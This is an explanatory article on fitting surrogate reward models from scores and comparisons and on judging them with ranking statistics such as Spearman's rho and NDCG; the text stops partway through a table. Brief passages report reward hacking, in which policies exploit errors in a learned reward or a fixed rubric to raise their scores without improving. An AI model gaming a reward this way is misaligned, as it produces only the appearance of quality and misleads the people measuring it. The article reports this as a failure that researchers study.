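# Learning a surrogate reward from scores and comparisons, and checking its ranking against the true reward

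## What is a surrogate reward, and why judge it by its ranking?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards the outputs that earn higher rewards. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the quality they care about, and asking a person to score every output would take far too long. A surrogate reward is a function that engineers fit to a limited set of judgements and use in place of the true reward while the system trains. When the function is a neural language model, it is usually called a "reward model". Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots.

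Document summarisation is a useful example because researchers worked out much of the method on it. Call the document x and a candidate summary y. The system being trained is the policy, π(y | x), which gives each possible summary of x a probability. The ground-truth reward r(x, y) is the quality of the summary, and the aim is a policy whose summaries have a high average reward, Σ π(y | x) r(x, y). Judgements of quality come from an oracle, which may be a person, an automatic metric or another model. Its feedback is pointwise if it scores one summary by itself, and pairwise if it picks the better of two summaries of the same document.

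### Why a surrogate is needed

Even a short summary has too many candidates for anyone to judge them all. In *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) built summaries of at most 100 words by picking sentences from groups of documents on one topic. The average number of sentences per group ranged from 265 to 378 across their three datasets. There are almost 20 billion ways to choose five sentences from 300.

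Reinforcement learning samples only a small part of such a space, but that part is still large. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged it impractical to use human feedback directly as the reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they learned a reward from human comparisons and trained the system on that. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

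The common automatic metrics for text are quick to compute, but they compare a candidate with a reference answer that a person wrote, and a new document usually has no such answer. Gao and colleagues needed a reward that worked without one, because their system trained a fresh policy for every new document. From documents that did have reference summaries, they learned a function that scores a summary using features of the summary and the document alone.

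### The procedure

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) carried out the whole procedure at OpenAI on Reddit posts. They began with a language model they had trained to imitate the summaries people had written of their own posts.

For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the human-written originals. Paid labellers then chose the better of two summaries of a post. The resulting dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and collecting the training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

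To fit the reward model, the researchers took a copy of the language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They trained this network so that the difference between its numbers for two summaries predicted, as accurately as possible, which one the labeller had chosen. The network's input was the post and a summary, and it needed no reference summary.

The researchers then tested the reward model on judgements they had not used to fit it. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised its accuracy on these judgements by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. They also tested the reward model on summaries of news articles, although they had trained it only on Reddit posts. The larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time, so no surrogate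 could match all of their individual choices.

They then trained the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen. Otherwise, too much training on the surrogate can lower the true quality, which is called overoptimisation. Labellers can then judge samples from the new policy, and the cycle can repeat. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

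Gao and colleagues followed the same steps with much simpler parts. They generated 3,000 random summaries for each group of documents, took their judgements from an automatic metric, and fitted a linear function of hand-designed features. They tried both pointwise scores and comparisons, drawing 100,000 pairs for the comparisons. On held-out documents, they measured how closely the function's ranking of the candidate summaries matched the metric's, using two standard ranking statistics, Spearman's rho and NDCG.

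### Why order is the natural first check

Suppose that three summaries of a document have true rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and that a surrogate gives them 12, 3 and −40. The surrogate's scores are useless as estimates of the true rewards, but they work for choosing a summary because the best one still has the highest score. The same holds for best-of-n selection, which draws n summaries and keeps the one with the highest surrogate reward, as long as the surrogate ranks the summaries in the same order as the true reward.

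*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) turns this observation into a criterion called order consistency. For any two outputs whose true rewards differ, the difference in surrogate reward must have the same sign as the difference in true reward. A surrogate that meets this criterion equals h(r), where r is the true reward and h is a strictly increasing function. Sun and colleagues argue that knowing the reward up to such a function is enough to pick out good responses.

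Comparison data also give a reason to judge a surrogate reward by its ranking. The usual statistical model of comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no predicted choice. If judges only compare summaries of the same document, the constant can even differ between documents. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

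Comparisons determine the unit of the reward only under an assumption about how noisy the judge is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the same model with the difference in reward divided by a noise parameter β. Doubling both β and all the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. A judge who never makes a mistake provides even less information about the unit, because the better summary always wins, whether the gap in reward is tiny or huge. A check that compared the raw reward values would therefore largely test conventions that the judge's comparisons don't determine.

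Judging a surrogate by its ranking is also practical, because it requires only preference labels, which people can supply, and no access to the true reward. This is largely why ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the surrogate puts the truly better output first, is popular. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the primary metric for reward models in RLHF. But training depends on more than the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a surrogate with a perfect ranking can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

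### What stands for the truth in an experiment

Researchers check a ranking by comparing it with another one. In an experiment, the ground truth is whatever score they choose to treat as true, so the meaning of "good agreement" depends on that choice.

Work on summarisation has often used ROUGE as the ground truth. ROUGE measures how many words and short phrases a summary shares with one or more reference summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. In the recall version, the score is the share of the reference's words or pairs that the summary contains.

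Gao and colleagues used ROUGE-1 recall plus ROUGE-2 recall, doubling the latter because the best extractive summaries usually score about half as high on it. High agreement with such a metric shows that a surrogate can predict the metric's output without seeing the reference summary the metric uses, but it is weak evidence about what readers would think. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labellers' choice between two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. ROUGE thus seems to lose what little ability it has to tell summaries apart as the summaries improve. *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2022) reports 55.3% agreement for summaries of conversations.

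Human ratings, averaged over several people, come closer to what we want to know. Averaging cancels errors that differ from rater to rater, but it doesn't remove a shared bias or errors that come from all the raters misreading the instructions in the same way. Such shared errors are a real risk. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully because labellers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. After this training, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A surrogate that agrees with averaged ratings matches the taste of a particular group of people working under particular instructions, and other readers may not share that taste.

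Ratings are also expensive, and tracking the true reward throughout training takes many of them. Experimenters often use a second, larger reward model as the "gold" standard instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a widely copied version of this set-up. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and surrogates with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a similar set-up on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, surrogates of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

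A gold model can score any output, including the odd ones that appear late in training, and experimenters can vary the amount of data or noise. But a gold model is itself a learned reward and makes errors. If a surrogate agrees with it, the experiment has shown that one network's ranking can be recovered from comparisons. It has not shown that the surrogate matches human preferences, and the surrogate may be reproducing the gold model's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models from different companies, counts a criterion only when all three agree, and calls the result "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The panel's members matched human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders match one another.

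Some tasks come with an answer that a program can check. Christiano and colleagues used the games' own scores: a synthetic oracle preferred whichever clip had earned more points, and the researchers could then measure how many points the trained program won. In mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with a known solution, and in coding it runs a set of tests. This is the most reliable kind of ground truth, though Shang and colleagues warn that it too is often imperfect. Checks on mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer's format, and no set of tests covers everything that a piece of code might do. A check that returns only right or wrong also gives a very coarse ranking. It can show whether a surrogate ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, but not whether it ranks the correct answers in the right order.

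### Where the method comes from and where it is used

Researchers were fitting scoring functions to judgements before they applied the method to language models. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to learning to rank, a branch of information retrieval concerned with ordering search results. There, the judgements were either clicks or explicit ratings of documents, and the fitted function determined which results a user would see first. The distinction between pointwise and pairwise feedback also belongs to this field, as does listwise feedback, in which the oracle evaluates a whole ranking at once.

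The second source is preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to at least 2011, and they took their basic approach from two of these papers. The earlier systems dealt with small problems and assumed the reward was a simple function of hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used neural networks instead and made the method work on video games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts.

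In 2026, reinforcement learning for language models uses both learned rewards and automatic checkers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time and takes very little compute, whereas a policy can exploit errors in a learned approximation. Most mathematics and coding tasks are now checked this way. Open-ended tasks are harder to check with a program because, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains, a request may have many valid answers, and an answer may satisfy only some aspects of the request. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) lists summarisation and creative writing among the tasks for which no verifier exists.

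For such tasks, developers use reward models trained on preferences or use a language model as a judge. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and its verdicts on them add up to one score. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies rubrics to short fiction and health questions, and finds that training against a fixed rubric lets the policy raise its score without writing any better. Many systems mix the two kinds of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes several that add a program's correctness check to a learned score for everything the program cannot check.

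## How is a reward fitted to scores and to comparisons?

Engineers fit a surrogate reward s(x, y) by adjusting its parameters to minimize a loss, which measures how badly the function's outputs match the oracle's judgements. The function has the same form whether the judgements are scores or comparisons, and only the loss changes. A reward model's name may therefore not show which kind of judgement it was fitted to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, calls one of its reward models "pointwise" because it scores one response at a time, although the developers fitted it to comparisons.

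### Squared error on scores

With pointwise feedback, fitting a reward is ordinary regression. If the oracle gives output yᵢ the score tᵢ, the mean squared error over N outputs is

L = (1/N) Σ (tᵢ − s(x, yᵢ))²

This loss pushes each prediction towards its own target, independently of the other outputs. An error of 2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 1.

Gao and colleagues used each summary's rank as the target instead of the oracle's raw score. They defined rank as the number of candidates of equal or lower quality, counting the summary itself, so the best of 3,000 summaries has a target of 3,000. Ranks put every document on the same scale, but they discard how much better one summary is than the next.

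A small squared error does not guarantee the right order. Suppose five summaries have true values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a surrogate predicts 4.4, 4.6, 3, 2 and 1. Its mean squared error is (2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.144, but it ranks the second-best summary first. A surrogate that predicts 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 has a mean squared error of 25 but ranks all five summaries correctly.

Two surrogates with the same squared error can lead to different choices. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Decision-Focused Learning* with four options whose true costs are 0, −5, 2 and −3, where the aim is to pick the cheapest. One model predicts costs of 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the other predicts 0, −11, 5 and −6. Both have a total squared error of 54. The first model leads to the third option, which is the most expensive, while the second leads to the cheapest.

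A small squared error limits how wrong the ranking can be. If every prediction is within 0.6 of the truth, any two outputs whose true values differ by more than 1.2 will be ranked correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) similarly proves that a smaller squared error on individual scores gives a tighter upper bound on the error in predicted preference probabilities. The guarantee is weakest for outputs of nearly equal quality, which is a drawback when a policy has to choose among several good candidates.

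### Cross-entropy on comparisons

With pairwise feedback there is no target number, so the fit needs a model of how rewards produce choices. The Bradley-Terry model begins by giving each output a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

An output with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. A neural network can return negative numbers, so engineers set p = exp(s), which is positive for any score s. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s(A)) then gives the formula introduced earlier:

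P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one player beats the other.

The next step is to find the parameters that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Write d for the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(d) over all the comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

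L = −Σ log σ(d) = Σ log(1 + exp(−d))

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Minimizing the loss pushes the preferred output's reward above the rejected output's. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so widening the gap always lowers it further.

Cross-entropy ranks the two surrogates for the five summaries in the opposite order to squared error. Averaged over the ten pairs of summaries, it is 0.17 for the surrogate that predicts 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and 0.22 for the surrogate that puts the wrong summary first.

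The model makes the strong assumption that the odds of judges' preferences multiply. If judges prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by nine to one. Real judges may prefer A to C by only two to one, or may even prefer C, and then no set of scores can reproduce their choices exactly.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what the fit produces when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Minimising cross-entropy gives the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the judges' own, on an average that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. In this case, the fitted reward therefore depends partly on which pairs the engineers chose to collect.

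Pukdee and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when engineers build pairs artificially, drawing every winner from a "good" generator and every loser, independently, from a "bad" one. The fitted score of an output is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of producing it to the bad generator's. This surrogate learns to tell the two generators apart, so it learns quality only if quality is what distinguishes them.

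### Losses with a margin

The margin ranking loss, also called the pairwise hinge loss, doesn't involve probabilities. For each comparison it is

L = max(0, 1 − d)

The loss is zero when the preferred output scores at least 1 point higher than the other. Otherwise, the loss equals the number of points by which the lead falls short of 1. The margin of 1 is a convention. In a linear model with no penalty on large weights, a margin of 2 would double all the scores.

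This loss treats every pair alike, whether the preferred summary is slightly better or far better. Gao and colleagues also tried an improved version, which they credit to Agarwal and Collins (2010), in *Maximum Margin Ranking Algorithms for Information Retrieval*. It replaces the fixed margin with the true difference in rank between the two outputs:

L = max(0, |rank(A) − rank(B)| − d)

The improved loss needs pointwise information to rank the candidates and a comparison to show which of two is better. In the summarisation experiment, one automatic metric supplied both. With thousands of candidates, the better one's score may have to exceed the other's by thousands, so the scores must spread over roughly the same range as the ranks.

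The table compares the three losses on a pair in which the judge prefers A and A's true rank is 3 places above B's. It gives each loss when the surrogate scores A 2 points above B, equal to B, or 2 points below B.

| Score gap d | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Improved margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 3 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 | 5 |

In the first row, the surrogate's order is already correct, so the margin loss is zero and the cross-entropy loss is close to zero. The improved loss still pushes A and B apart, because their scores differ by 2 and their ranks by 3.

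The improved loss only sets a minimum for the predicted score gap, so a gap of 5 would also give a loss of zero, even though the true gap is 3. Mandi and colleagues describe a stricter alternative that squares the difference between the predicted and true gaps, so a predicted gap of 5 would give a loss of (5 − 3)² = 4. That loss fits the spacing between outputs as well as their order.

The cross-entropy loss can also include a margin. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the version Meta used for Llama 2, −log σ(d − m), where d is the score gap and m grows with the strength of the preference. If labellers rated the two responses 5 and 2, m could be 3, and the loss at d = 2 would rise from 0.13 to 1.31. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing smaller gains at larger scale.

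### Which pairs drive the fit

Engineers minimise these losses by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps. The effect of a pair on each step depends on the slope of its loss. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the score gap is

dL/dd = σ(d) − 1

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is equal in size to the probability that the surrogate gives to the choice the judge did not make. The slope is −0.12 for a gap of 2, −0.50 for a gap of 0 and −0.88 for a gap of −2. When the surrogate has a pair in the right order by 5 points, the slope is only −0.007. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the surrogate puts in the wrong order or scores nearly equally.

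The margin loss and the improved loss both have a slope of −1 until the preferred output leads by the required margin, and 0 after that. Under the improved loss, a badly misordered pair with a wide rank gap adds more to the total loss, but its gradient with respect to the scores is no larger than that of any other pair still short of its margin. The pair keeps contributing to the gradient for longer, because its scores must move as far apart as its ranks.

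Because misordered pairs have the most influence on the fit, labelling mistakes can distort it. If a labeller presses the wrong key on an easy pair, a good surrogate will disagree strongly with the label, and the pair will have almost the maximum influence. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some errors however obvious the right answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This changes the predicted probability from σ(d) to 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05. When the gap d is −10, the ordinary loss is 10, while the adjusted loss is about 3 and its slope is close to zero, so the pair has almost no influence on the fit.

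For a neural network, the size of a step also depends on how the network represents the two outputs internally. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters θ is

(σ(d) − 1) · ∇θ(s(A) − s(B))

The second factor tends to be small when the network represents A and B almost identically. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that in the final layer the size of the update is exactly |σ(d) − 1| multiplied by the distance between the two representations. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal of a harmful request and an answer to it are very different texts, and the network places their representations far apart. In another, a correct program and the same program with one logical error have almost the same representation, so the pair produces a weak update even when the network ranks the two in the wrong order.

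Xie and colleagues observed this effect in practice. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, updates were larger when the representations were farther apart, so the loss formula only partly determines which pairs a reward model learns from. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates on average. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each pair's loss inversely to its distance, which raised results on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some experiments.

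### What comparisons leave undetermined

Every pairwise loss described so far depends on the scores only through the gap d, so adding a constant c(x) to all the scores for an input x changes none of these losses. In a linear model like the one Gao and colleagues used, a feature that depends on the document alone, such as its length, cancels out of every comparison, so the data contain no information about its weight.

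The missing constant doesn't affect which policy is best. For a policy π, the average surrogate reward on input x becomes

Σ π(y | x) (s(x, y) + c(x)) = Σ π(y | x) s(x, y) + c(x)

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, so their order stays the same. The constant matters when someone compares scores across inputs. If a summary of one document scores 3 and a summary of another scores 2, the comparisons provide no basis for calling the first one better. For the same reason, a rule such as "discard everything below 1" has no clear meaning. Regression on raw scores doesn't have this problem, since each target fixes a level as well as an order.

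The same ambiguity can arise within a single input. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data don't determine whether A is better than C. A neural network will still score both, based on what it has learned from other examples. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that determine how much data the fit needs. One is how well the comparisons connect the outputs. The other is the size of the true gaps between outputs, since a judge's choices are more consistent when one output is clearly better.

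### Turning scores into pairs

Developers often have ratings but want to use a pairwise loss. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to label the higher-rated output as chosen and the lower-rated one as rejected, then discard the ratings. The loss then treats a 5 against a 2 the same as a 5 against a 4. The data also no longer shows how good the outputs were overall, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones each produce one chosen and one rejected output.

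Noisy judges make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, so their mistakes give a clue to the size of the gap. Pairs computed from a fixed set of ratings lack this clue because the output with the higher rating always wins. The Llama 2 margin and the improved margin loss both add the size of the gap back.

Turning scores into pairs also produces far more examples. N outputs give N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 3,000 outputs give about 4.5 million, which is why Gao and colleagues used only a sample. Mandi and colleagues suggest pairing only the best option with each of the others, which gives N − 1 pairs and focuses the fit on identifying the best option.

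Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent evidence. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Lambert explains that when the developers shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The developers solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses no longer counted six times as much as one with four.

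Some comparisons have no winner. Christiano and colleagues let their labellers mark two clips as equally good, and they treated such a tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together. When labellers said they could not compare the clips at all, the researchers left the pair out, because being unable to compare two clips is different from judging them equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead uses an extended Bradley-Terry model in which a tie is a third result with its own probability. The paper had no human preference data with labelled ties to test this model on, because such data are expensive and slow to collect.

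A judge can also rank K outputs at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of the K outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an output with score s is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the outputs still available. If three outputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, and with two outputs it is the ordinary cross-entropy. InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs instead. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that for a linear reward both methods converge on the true parameters as the data grow, but using the whole ranking gives estimates with a lower variance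 in large samples. In practice K has to be small, because people find it hard to keep many items in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

### Written judgements trained on comparisons

The reward models described so far return a number without explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Many such models read two responses and name the better one, which makes them easy to train on comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes giving the model a reward of 1 for naming the response that people preferred and 0 for naming the other. Training a model that reads one response and writes a score is less straightforward, because a comparison does not include a correct score.

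Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a language model to read a prompt and a single response, write a critique, and then give a score. Because the model samples its text from a probability distribution, it can produce different critiques and scores for the same response. For each comparison in the training data, the researchers sample four judgements of the preferred response and four of the rejected one.

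A judgement of the preferred response gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and a judgement of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. Otherwise, the judgement gets −1. Suppose the preferred response receives scores of 8, 7, 6 and 4 (average 6.25), and the rejected response receives 7, 5, 5 and 3 (average 5). The judgements that gave the preferred response a 4 and the rejected response a 7 get −1, and the other six get +1.

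A reinforcement learning algorithm then compares each judgement with the other three for the same response. It makes critiques and scores that received above-average reward more likely, and the others less likely. If all four received the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. So, as with cross-entropy, pairs the model already ranks reliably have little effect.

Song and colleagues also tried a reward taken directly from the Bradley-Terry model. They compared each judgement with the four judgements of the other response and set its reward to the average of σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Training collapsed, and the scores ran to the extremes. This reward keeps rising as the scores move apart, even when their order is already correct. Cross-entropy also favours a wider gap, but its slope fades as the gap grows. The algorithm that trained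 the judge rescales the rewards within each group, which can turn a tiny advantage back into a large one. The +1 or −1 rule avoids this problem because it gives no extra reward for a wider gap.

The researchers made some use of the strength of each preference, which was labelled on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They dropped the weakest preferences and required a lead of one point for "much better" pairs, which raised average accuracy on two benchmarks by 1.1 percentage points. The improved margin loss similarly requires a wider gap between outputs whose ranks are further apart.

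Others have trained single-response judges from comparisons in similar ways. *PaTaRM* (2025) also samples several judgements of each response and rewards those consistent with the known preference. *CE-RM* (2026) first filters the data, keeping about 29,000 pairs that a small language model ranked correctly at most 60% of the time. This removes many of the easy pairs that would teach the judge little.

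The main reason to use single scores is that they take less computation than pairwise comparisons. During training, a policy generates several responses to each prompt, and every response needs a reward. Scoring n responses one at a time takes n evaluations, whereas comparing them all in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for 100 responses. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt. IRPM, which scores responses one at a time, needed eight evaluations per prompt, while RRM, a pairwise judge that compared each response with four others, needed 32 comparisons. Compared with RM-R1, another pairwise judge, IRPM cut the time spent computing rewards from 560 to 210 seconds per training step. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train, but using it to train a policy saved 61 hours. A reward model that returns only a number was faster than either.

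Written scores also produce ties, because the model often gives two responses the same score, as it did in 8.2% of the benchmark comparisons. Averaging eight judgements of each response reduced the figure to 0.47% and raised the largest model's average accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%. It also took eight times the computation, so averaging many judgements gives up much of the saving. *CharacterFlywheel* uses one model that scores single responses to guide the training, and a second that reads both responses together to help evaluate the results. Using two models also makes it harder for a policy to look good merely by exploiting the errors of the model that trained it.

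## What do Spearman's rho and NDCG measure?

Spearman's rho and NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) both compare the order of outputs by surrogate reward with their order by true reward. Rho gives every position the same weight, while NDCG gives the top positions the most. NDCG comes from research on search engines, where users look mainly at the first few results.

### Spearman's rho

To calculate rho, replace each reward with its rank and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no two outputs share a rank, the calculation simplifies to

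ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outputs and dᵢ is the difference between output i's two ranks. Rho is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Random orders average 0.

Suppose five outputs have true ranks of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where 5 is the best. A surrogate that swaps the top two ranks each of them one place off, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.90. Reversing the order gives differences of 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, whose squares add up to 40, so rho is −1.

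Rho therefore penalises an error at the top of the ranking no more than an equal error at the bottom. This matters because training and best-of-n selection both favour the outputs that the surrogate ranks highest. Suppose the surrogate ranks five outputs and keeps all but one in the correct order. Rho is 0 whether it puts the best output last or the worst output first, but best-of-five selection would return the second-best output in the first case and the worst in the second.

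### NDCG

NDCG starts from a weighted sum over the surrogate's list:

DCG = Σ G(y₍ᵣ₎) D(r)

Here y₍ᵣ₎ is the true value of the output that the surrogate ranks in position r. The gain G converts that value into a score, and the discount D gives the score less weight further down the list. The standard discount is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the first five positions. NDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the perfect order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

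In the five-output example, each output's gain equals its rank value. The perfect order has a DCG of 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.43 + 1 × 0.39 = 10.27. Swapping the top two outputs lowers the DCG to 9.90, for an NDCG of 0.964. Swapping the bottom two lowers it to 10.23, for an NDCG of 0.996. The swap at the top therefore reduces the score about eight times as much as the swap at the bottom.

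The reversed order still has an NDCG of 0.72, the lowest possible value for these five outputs. NDCG stays well above zero because every output adds to the score at any position. A random order averages 0.86, so a surrogate with that NDCG has done no better than chance, even though 0.86 would be an excellent rho. One remedy is to rescale NDCG so that a random order scores 0 on average and a perfect order scores 1, which changes the 0.964 for the swap at the top to 0.74.

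NDCG's floor rises as the list gets longer. With 3,000 outputs and the same gain and discount, a random order averages about 0.92 and a reversed one scores 0.83. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that standard NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking function as the number of items grows. This happens because the discount falls so slowly that, in a very long list, most of the total weight lies on positions that count almost equally.

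Wang and colleagues also proved that NDCG can still distinguish between ranking functions. If two functions differ substantially, NDCG will almost certainly rank the same one higher on every sufficiently large dataset. They checked this on web search data with 40 queries and 5,000 documents for each. The NDCG curves for two trained rankers and a random one nearly coincided, but they were clearly separate when magnified. So NDCG is safer for comparing two surrogates on the same outputs than for judging one surrogate by the size of its score.

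### Kendall's tau and ranking accuracy

Two other common measures count pairs. Of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of outputs, let C be the number that the surrogate puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order. Without ties,

accuracy = C / (C + D)

τ = (C − D) / (C + D) = 2 × accuracy − 1

Kendall's tau and ranking accuracy therefore give the same information on different scales. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. Swapping two neighbours in the correct ranking of the five outputs puts one of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so accuracy is 0.90 and tau is 0.80 wherever the swap occurs.

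Rho usually rises and falls with tau, but it squares the distance between each output's two ranks, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones. With five outputs numbered from best to worst, a surrogate that puts the best output last and keeps the others in order gets four pairs wrong, for a tau of 0.20 and a rho of 0. A surrogate that orders them 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 also gets four pairs wrong and has the same tau, but its rho is 0.50.

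Accuracy is popular because it needs only labelled pairs, while a useful rho or NDCG needs scores or a full ranking for several outputs per prompt. Most preference datasets have only one comparison per prompt. RewardBench, for example, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, 5,970 in total. With two responses, rho and tau can only be 1 or −1, and their average over prompts is again 2 × accuracy − 1.

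Accuracy ignores how far apart two outputs are, both in the surrogate's scores and in true reward. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, makes the same criticism of tau. Small preferences count as much as large ones, so tiny errors that reverse the order of nearly equal translations can distort the result. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. A reward model may score 95% on pairs of good and terrible answers but 60% on pairs drawn from one policy, which are the kind it sees during training.

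### The gain, the cut-off and the discount

Some choices that papers mention only briefly can change the values a lot. The table gives the measures for several orders of the five outputs. The last two columns show NDCG with a steeper gain, 2^y − 1, and NDCG@1, which counts only the output ranked first.

| Surrogate's order | Rho | Tau | Accuracy | NDCG | NDCG, steeper gain | NDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
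| Top two swapped | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.871 | 0.80 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Best output last | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.901 | 0.730 | 0.80 |
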